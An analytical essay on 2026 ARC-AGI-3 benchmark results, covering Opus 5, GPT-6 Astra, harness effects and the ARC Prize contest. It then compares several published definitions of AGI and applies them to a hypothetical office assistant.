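The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises another possibility, that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. Unlike earlier models, Opus 5 was developed after the benchmark's format became public. Anthropic could, for example, have paid people to label useful moves, failed attempts and recoveries, and then rewarded the model for exploring and correcting itself. Nobody has shown that Anthropic did this, and the hidden games would still have been new to the model.

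Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Witness, offers a partial check. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, but on ARC-AGI-3 it was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable-class models, which scored about 20%. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning said one would expect this if Anthropic had trained the model on this kind of game.

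Kamradt replied that the first puzzle may not test novelty, because its mechanics are familiar, and that the second may be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while trailing far behind overall. This answers the two examples well but the overall pattern less well. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness more broadly, but maintained that the gains were far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

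Some of that difference could come from the scoring. Because RHAE squares the ratio, a model that cuts its moves from five times the human number to one and a half times raises its score from 4% to 44%, an elevenfold gain for 70% fewer moves. Without the squaring, the same progress would raise the score by a much smaller factor.

Ning compares ARC-AGI-3 to the early coding benchmarks. Developers trained hardest on whatever those tests measured, then added increasingly unusual cases, and ended up with models that could do a wide range of programming. If the same happens with games, training on the format would explain the first jump in scores and still lead to a general skill. But models would have needed a great deal of practice to acquire that skill, so people would still be ahead on a measure that counts past training.

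### Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with both of its harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort. Between moves, the Standard harness kept only the notes Astra wrote, while the Provider Adapter also preserved the model's reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
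| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, Astra's score depended little on how much it reasoned. Even with reasoning turned off, it scored 34 points higher than its best result under the Standard harness. On the combinations of game and effort that it solved under both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and took less than a third of the time, presumably because it didn't have to keep working out the same things.

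The oddest result is that, under the Standard harness, low reasoning effort led to worse results than no reasoning. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to put its thoughts in its visible notes, which the harness keeps. With low effort, it may have reached some conclusions in private and then lost them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* put Astra's 99.9% in a table beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, with a footnote about Astra's two changed settings. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, was among the outlets that had repeated the comparison.

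The title of Constantin's article goes too far, though. Sol had scored only 38.3% with the same two settings, on easier games. Under the Standard harness, scores on the semi-private games rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. So Astra played much better than Sol with or without the adapter, but it needed the adapter to get close to 100%.

### Faster than the people who finished

In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize wrote that by this measure the model had "matched and surpassed human parity".

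The baseline leaves out people who gave up on a level, and only 42% of attempts at the public games succeeded. Counting the players who gave up as needing more actions than anyone who finished would raise the median on most of the later levels and leave it undefined on some. Astra's lead over the typical tester is therefore probably larger than the figures show.

Astra's Standard result, 62.7% on the semi-private games, was also higher than OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester on the easier public games. By that comparison, Astra had overtaken ordinary people even under the harness that handicapped it, though it was still well short of the 100% standard.

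Astra didn't beat the baseline on the other 4% of levels, which is about 13 or more, since the semi-private set has at least 330. These levels are weak evidence of a learning gap, even though the learning-gap criterion, read literally, might seem to disqualify Astra for any one of them. A learner with no weakness will sometimes be unlucky on a level, and the baseline on some last levels may come from only two or three people. To find a real gap, ARC Prize would have to run the same games several times and see whether Astra kept falling behind in the same places.

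Leading models turned out to be more all-or-nothing than ARC Prize had expected. Once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, ARC Prize thought that action efficiency would still separate people from AI, and that even a model that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. That remains true of programs that rely on brute force.

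If ARC Prize's description is right, the low scores in the spring mostly came from models that hadn't learned the games at all, rather than from models that learned them slowly. The limit of five times as many actions as humans took may exaggerate this pattern, since it hides any model that would have understood a game later. But the limit still allowed for models that needed two or three times as many actions as humans, and apparently there were few of those.

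Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. For each game, it invented a shorthand to record where objects were, what they did and which moves it had planned. One entry from a game called wa30 reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player was carrying nothing. Other models had kept similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise.

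ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which it could write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for navigation, then added programs for handling combat, tracking the guards' patrols, and comparing its predictions with what happened. Schema had prescribed much the same method in July. By September, Astra was building such tools for itself, as Kamradt had said an AGI should. Human testers had no code or scratch pad, so ARC Prize doesn't treat these results as a comparison with people.

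### The "AGI era"

According to Constantin, OpenAI declared the AGI era because of the 99.9% score. Its announcement quoted Kamradt, who called Astra the best model ARC Prize had tested and said it was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and repeated its statement from the launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI had arrived. Its main reason is that the games are much simpler than the world. They are small and have definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Someone learning to run a restaurant, by contrast, may find that the same menu fills the place one week and draws few customers the next, and may need months to find out which of several changes helped.

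ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness. This gives it a second, weaker argument against calling Astra AGI. The argument is weaker because people who had to rely on written notes might well score 62.7% or less. The Standard harness is useful for comparing models and testing how well they select what to write down, but it doesn't put them in the same position as the people who set the baseline.

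### By December

Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on 17 November. The ARC Prize Foundation published its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal gives the Standard scores for three of these models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
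| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable's 97.7% is presumably an adapter score, since it is far above Fable's Standard score. Fable 5.2 leads under the Standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. The adapter scores are saturated, so the differences between them are too small to mean much. The Standard scores still separate the models, although partly by how well they take notes.

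Many other models score far below these scores. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in November, well above the average person, but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. Some of these models might do better with more of their memory intact. But such a large difference between the two tests suggests that learning from demonstrations and learning by exploring are fairly separate skills, and that matching humans on one kind of task may be little evidence of matching them on another. This supports ARC Prize's refusal to treat any one of its tests as proof of AGI.

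The Foundation also announced the winners of its contest, in which competitors submit programs that can run without the internet. Tufa Labs won on the games with 72.6%. Yi-Chia Chen's entry came second, 1.4 percentage points behind, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). On ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed 85%, and Chen's 91.3% was nearly four times the previous year's winning score. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first prize for a research paper on another approach to memory, which keeps a complete history of what the model has seen and done and lets the model search it with code.

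### Whether the target keeps moving

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to measure what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. This will be the fourth test in the series, and critics can fairly ask whether any result would satisfy the designers.

ARC Prize can answer that it never said passing one of its tests would be enough, and that Chollet and Donkers had both said it would not be, before models did well on the games. ARC Prize (2025) had also adopted Chollet's stopping rule, which is to keep looking for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI until none can be found, so a new test continues that search.

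The search seems to be getting harder. Models took five years to score above 80% on ARC-AGI-1, eleven months on ARC-AGI-2 and a little over five months on ARC-AGI-3, even though ARC Prize had hired eleven game developers to make ARC-AGI-3. If ARC Prize's rule is right, this should count as evidence that AGI is getting closer.

The reply also overlooks that if failing a test counts against a system being AGI, passing it must count at least slightly in favour. How much depends on how likely a system that isn't AGI was to pass. Suppose someone thought a model had a 5% chance of being AGI, and that an AGI would certainly pass. A pass should raise that estimate to 72% if only 2% of other systems could pass, but only to about 10% if half of them could.

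ARC Prize wrongly expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, which suggests that it didn't expect a system short of AGI to do what Astra did. It can now conclude either that Astra is more likely to be AGI than it would otherwise have thought, or that the test was easier to pass without being AGI than it had supposed. Its description of the games as narrow and closed-ended suggests the second. That may be correct, but the games were just as narrow in March, when ARC Prize used the scores on them to argue that AGI had not arrived.

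The complaint is strongest against the change from testing learning to testing invention. ARC Prize defines AGI by learning efficiency and treats the ability to learn as a prerequisite for invention. A system that learned everything as efficiently as people do, but never had an original idea, would be AGI under that definition and could fail ARC-AGI-4.

Whether this matters will depend on the tasks. Ordinary people often invent small things, such as a way to get a sofa round a tight corner, and a test of such problems would still fit Chollet's rule about tasks that are easy for regular humans. If the tasks need originality that few people have, most people would fail them too, and ARC Prize would have replaced its criterion with a more demanding one.

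### Invention outside the games

Mathematics already provides some evidence about invention. The ARC Prize team itself pointed to OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations and to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The team thinks these proofs drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, namely finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. It says AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. There could still be an invention gap in deciding which problems to state. But mathematicians had worked on the fully stated Riemann hypothesis for over 160 years, so it would be strange to say that solving it took no new ideas.

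Everyday use has exposed a more ordinary weakness. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what a user wanted. The same model scored 100% on games in which the player has to discover the goal. Those games have a right answer, and the level ends when the player reaches it. A request for help with a report may have several reasonable readings, and the model may get no sign that it has picked the wrong one until it has finished the work.

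## Other ways to decide whether AGI has arrived

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people may one day look back and ask when AGI began. "I think it might be about this model," he added, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A few days later, Jensen Huang wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test. ARC Prize, which defines AGI by learning efficiency, declined to call Astra AGI. The three probably mean different things by AGI, in which case they don't disagree about Astra.

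Most of the other criteria are based on what a system can do. Some leave out learning, some include it as one ability among several, and one is similar to the learning-gap criterion.

### Most of the work that people pay for

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" presumably means more than half. Under this definition, learning matters only as far as the work requires it.

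It is hard to say what counts as more than half of the work, because the value of work changes. Suppose that in a small economy people earn $60 million a year from translation and $40 million from nursing. A system that translates better than anyone outperforms people at 60% of the work, so it is AGI by this measure. If it then lowers the price of those translations to $5 million a year, it outperforms people at only 11% of the work and is no longer AGI.

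The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025) that as automated tasks lose value, people move to other tasks. An evaluator could avoid this problem by using a list of tasks and their prices from a fixed date.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection, which is harder to avoid, is that the charter describes the state of the world rather than a property of an AI system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people, which we shouldn't. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, had proposed getting round this by asking what a system could do if people let it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that testers can imitate real workplaces well enough to find out.

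Tests of office work have other limits. GDPval-AA asks models to produce documents, spreadsheets and diagrams. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, another AI model compares two models' outputs, and the results are turned into Elo ratings like those of chess players. GPT-5.2 had a rating of 1428 and GLM-4.7 had 1185, so by the usual formula GPT-5.2 should win about 80% of their comparisons. But the ratings only compare models with each other, so both models could be better or worse than a professional.

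Artificial Analysis, which runs GDPval-AA, says in *Intelligence Benchmarking* that it now bases the knowledge-work part of its main index on other tests, including a version of AutomationBench. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. These scores don't settle whether Astra meets the charter definition either, since people might also score well below 100%. But they suggest that a model can learn small games faster than people and still fail at a lot of office work. If so, passing ARC Prize's test may be easier than meeting the charter definition.

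An evaluator also has to judge each system separately, because a company's models could together outperform people at most work even if no single model does. For example, the AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model, not Astra, produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

OpenAI has since put less weight on AGI. According to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April focus less on a future AGI and more on existing problems.

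### Levels of performance

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a grid instead of a single threshold for AGI. They classified systems by *performance*, or how well a system does a task compared with people, and *generality*, or the range of tasks on which it does that well.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
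| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early program based on simple rules | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

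"Skilled" means having the skill in question, so to rate a system's English writing as Competent or higher, an evaluator would compare it with the writing of people who are literate and fluent in English. A system's general rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at a few of them.

Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI is closest to what many people have meant by "AGI". They match OpenAI's charter definition with Virtuoso AGI, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI is already here with Emerging AGI.

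They treat learning new skills as essential to generality, because developers can't prepare a system in advance for every possible use. But they don't specify how fast a system must learn. They also leave open whether it must pass the tests of learning or could make up for failing them by doing well on other tests.

If learning is required and evaluators score it like any other skill, a Competent AGI would have to learn about as well as a typical adult. This would be a milder version of the learning-gap criterion, since it would apply to learning overall and tolerate a gap on one game. If learning is instead one test among hundreds, a system could fail it and still be AGI.

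Morris and colleagues also don't specify which tasks to use or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people don't perform consistently on every task either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that there is no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, so those decisions still depend on the laboratory that wrote the framework.

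Another criticism is that the grid has only two columns, so a system that could do all legal and medical work but nothing else would be hard to place. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to treating generality as all or nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they proposed five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered.

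Todd noted in *Do we already have AGI?* in April 2026 that even the 2025 update of the framework rated the systems of the time as Emerging, but that rating predates Astra. The consultancy Forrester calls Astra "competent AGI" in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, but its definition only requires a competent AGI to work well within a specific domain under close supervision. Morris and colleagues would probably call such a system narrow.

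### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of ten abilities is based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10 percentage points, and a system is AGI if it scores 100%.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
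| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Learning is tested mainly under on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage. On-the-spot reasoning includes working out an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback on each attempt, which is quite close to what ARC Prize tests. Long-term memory storage covers what a system retains from earlier sessions. For example, a tester might explain a new balance sheet format on Monday and ask for a balance sheet in that format on Thursday. Speed measures how quickly a system reads, calculates or reacts, so a system could get full marks for it and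 still need thousands of examples to learn anything.

Neither model got any points for storage. Hendrycks and colleagues think this lack of continual learning may be the most important obstacle to AGI. They regard very long inputs as a workaround that hides the weakness. A model that mastered everything else but kept nothing between sessions would score 90%, which they warn would be misleading because the model would in effect have amnesia.

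*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the use of a simple average, which lets strengths in some abilities make up for weaknesses in others. GPT-5 would score zero if we multiplied its ten scores together and took the tenth root instead of adding them up.

But the choice of average doesn't affect which systems count as AGI, because with any of them a system gets 100% only if it has full marks in everything. The choice matters for claims about how close a system is to AGI, such as the claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way there.

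The main problem with the threshold is that it's very demanding. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all the tested abilities. Many well-educated adults would fall short because they can't keep a beat or draw a design from memory.

The scores are also out of date. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought no system was likely to reach 100% within a year. Astra would presumably do better than GPT-5 at on-the-spot reasoning, but nobody can convert its results on ARC Prize's games into points on this scale.

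Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who contributed to the paper, used a different standard when he rejected Huang's claim. According to the AGI Society, he referred to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet, and they had agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus could reasonably use one list to define AGI and another as evidence for it, but a system might satisfy only one of them.

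### Comparing ten faculties with a sample of people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a March 2026 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, takes a similar approach but without a total score. It lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

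The researchers propose giving AI systems and people the same hidden tasks, with the same instructions, examples and tools. The people would be a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. For each faculty, an evaluator would report what percentage of the sample the system outperformed.

The learning tests would fairly measure how efficiently people and models learn new tasks if everyone got the same examples. Suppose people and a model each see eight sentences in an invented language and then translate ten more. If the model gets fewer right, it has learned less from the same examples. Like a task-only count, this comparison would leave out pretraining.

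The paper also says that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. Learning is one of the listed faculties, so slow learning could be enough to show that a system isn't AGI. Of these alternatives, this is the closest to the learning-gap criterion. However, it averages over many learning tasks, so a poor result on one game wouldn't matter, and a lag in attention or social cognition could also rule out AGI.

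The threshold for lagging is less clear. The researchers say that a system below the median person in any faculty has significant weaknesses. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Mental abilities tend to be correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but most people would probably still have significant weaknesses by this standard. A system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would still want to look further before drawing conclusions.

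The researchers have so far drawn profiles only of hypothetical systems, because many of the tests don't exist. They found large gaps in tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and Google announced a public contest to help fill them. They left out creativity because it is hard to measure separately, although ARC Prize hopes to test something like it with ARC-AGI-4.

The framework also differs from ARC Prize's Standard condition in how it treats harnesses. The researchers would test a whole system with its built-in tools, since companies often don't disclose how the parts work and users get all of it. They admit this is a bit like deciding a person has become more intelligent because someone gave her a calculator. Under this approach, Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 would be more relevant than its 62.7%, at least if OpenAI's customers get the same memory features.

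### A milestone for forecasters

People who forecast AGI need a definition that will let them check later whether they were right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used one with no test of learning. It counts a commercially available system as AGI if:

- it can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation
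- it can do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation
- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This test avoids several problems with the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because it fixes the human standard at one date, states the share of tasks required and leaves out physical work. It is also much stricter, since a system that beat the best people in every occupation except one would fail.

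Survey respondents estimated when most members of the survey's panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, assuming it does, a middle date of 2050. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of forecasting on many subjects) gave 2047. Without the assumption that it happens before 2100, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the event becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s.

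The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when leading models still scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Another of its forecasts soon looked too low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long human experts take to do the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but it had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

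That one benchmark doesn't show that the panel's 2050 forecast is wrong, because a requirement that covers every occupation could take far longer to meet than one about software. But the panel didn't forecast when AI would learn as efficiently as people, which could happen before or after AI meets the broader requirement.

### Whether it matters when AGI arrives

Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no milestone for any of these criteria to identify. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Businesses will still need decades to build products, train staff and reorganize their work. Whether a system is dangerous depends on both its capabilities and how much power people give it.

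One way to sort definitions of AGI is by whether they concern a system's effects on the world, its inner workings or its behaviour in tests. Effects become clear only after they occur, inner workings are hard to observe, and developers can train systems to pass tests without making them useful. The learning-gap criterion has the last two problems. People often care about it because they want to know whether a machine learns as humans do, but ARC Prize can only measure behaviour, and developers have had reason to train for its games.

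They also describe an imaginary successor to o3 that could find any web page and run any program, but could learn lasting skills only when its developer retrained it. It would be superhuman at chess, for instance, because it could download a chess program. They say it would arguably be AGI under many definitions but would still fail badly at many real tasks.

A business learns very little about what to do from a company's announcement that it has built AGI. Someone whose contract mentions AGI may have to care, though. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. But the things people measure when deciding whether a system is AGI can still matter. A laboratory deciding whether to let a model examine its slides would want to know how many examples the model needs to learn the task, whether or not anyone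 calls it AGI.

### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a company sells an office assistant called Quill that outperforms 90% of professionals at 95% of office tasks. It hasn't mastered the other 5%, and it needs 20 times as much practice as a person to learn them. If a new clerk can learn one of these tasks in 10 attempts, Quill needs 200.

| Criterion | Is Quill AGI? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
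| OpenAI's charter | Probably | It outperforms most people at most office work, though physical work may count too |
| Levels of AGI, from Morris and colleagues | Probably, at the Expert level | It reaches the 90th percentile on most tasks, unless efficient learning is compulsory |
| Ten abilities, from Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | Slow learning is likely to cost it at least one point, and it needs all 100 |
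| Ten faculties, from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | No | It would lag far behind people in learning |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's survey | It depends | Its gaps could be spread out or all in one occupation |
| Learning-gap criterion | No | People learn the remaining tasks from less practice |

If physical work counts under the charter, Quill qualifies only if office work makes up at least about 53% of all paid work by value, since 95% of 53% is just over half. Under the survey's definition, Quill passes on performance if it is missing 5% of the tasks in every occupation, but fails if the missing tasks include most of what auditors do.

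The answer for the ten faculties is more definite because a test of learning has to use tasks that Quill doesn't already know, and Quill learns those slowly. After 10 attempts, a typical person would have learned the task, while Quill would have barely started to learn it. So a weakness that affects only 5% of Quill's present work could affect nearly all of its score for learning.

The 5% of office tasks that Quill can't do won't stay the same, so this is less unfair to Quill than it might seem. Suppose that each year unfamiliar tasks replace 10% of office tasks, and Quill learns none of them in time. Its share of tasks would fall from 95% to about 86% after one year and 45% after seven. It would then no longer do most office work, even though it had lost none of its skills. A system that had the same score today but learned as efficiently as people might stay near 95% throughout.

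The company could prevent much of this by retraining Quill, if it had enough examples of the new tasks. But even someone who defines AGI by performance has a reason to ask how efficiently a system learns.

### Learning as one part of a profile

A natural compromise is to report learning efficiency alongside a system's other abilities instead of giving a single verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's whole profile with its total score, and the ten-faculty framework consists almost entirely of such a profile. Quill's profile would show both that it is an expert at 95% of office tasks and that it needs 20 times as much practice as a person to learn the rest.

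The entry for learning would have to include what the testers counted, which tasks and people they used, and what the system could remember. Astra's entry might show that, on 55 short games, the model used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline when it could keep its reasoning between moves. Learning a job over six months would need a separate entry, which would be blank for most systems.

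People who define AGI by learning could object that a profile makes learning look like one ability among ten, when it is the source of many of the others. Ilya Sutskever's "superintelligent 15-year-old" would do badly on general knowledge and perhaps on mathematics, but could soon learn both. Giving each ability equal weight would underrate such a system. A profile doesn't require equal weights, but readers tend to add up or average the scores.

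The entries can also be hard to keep separate, as when o3 worked out the rules of some picture puzzles but drew the answers incorrectly.

The other drawback is that a profile doesn't give the yes or no answer some people need. They can set a limit that suits their purpose. A hospital that wants help with new diseases might reject Quill for learning too slowly, while a tax office with plenty of examples might buy it. They wouldn't have to agree on whether it was AGI.
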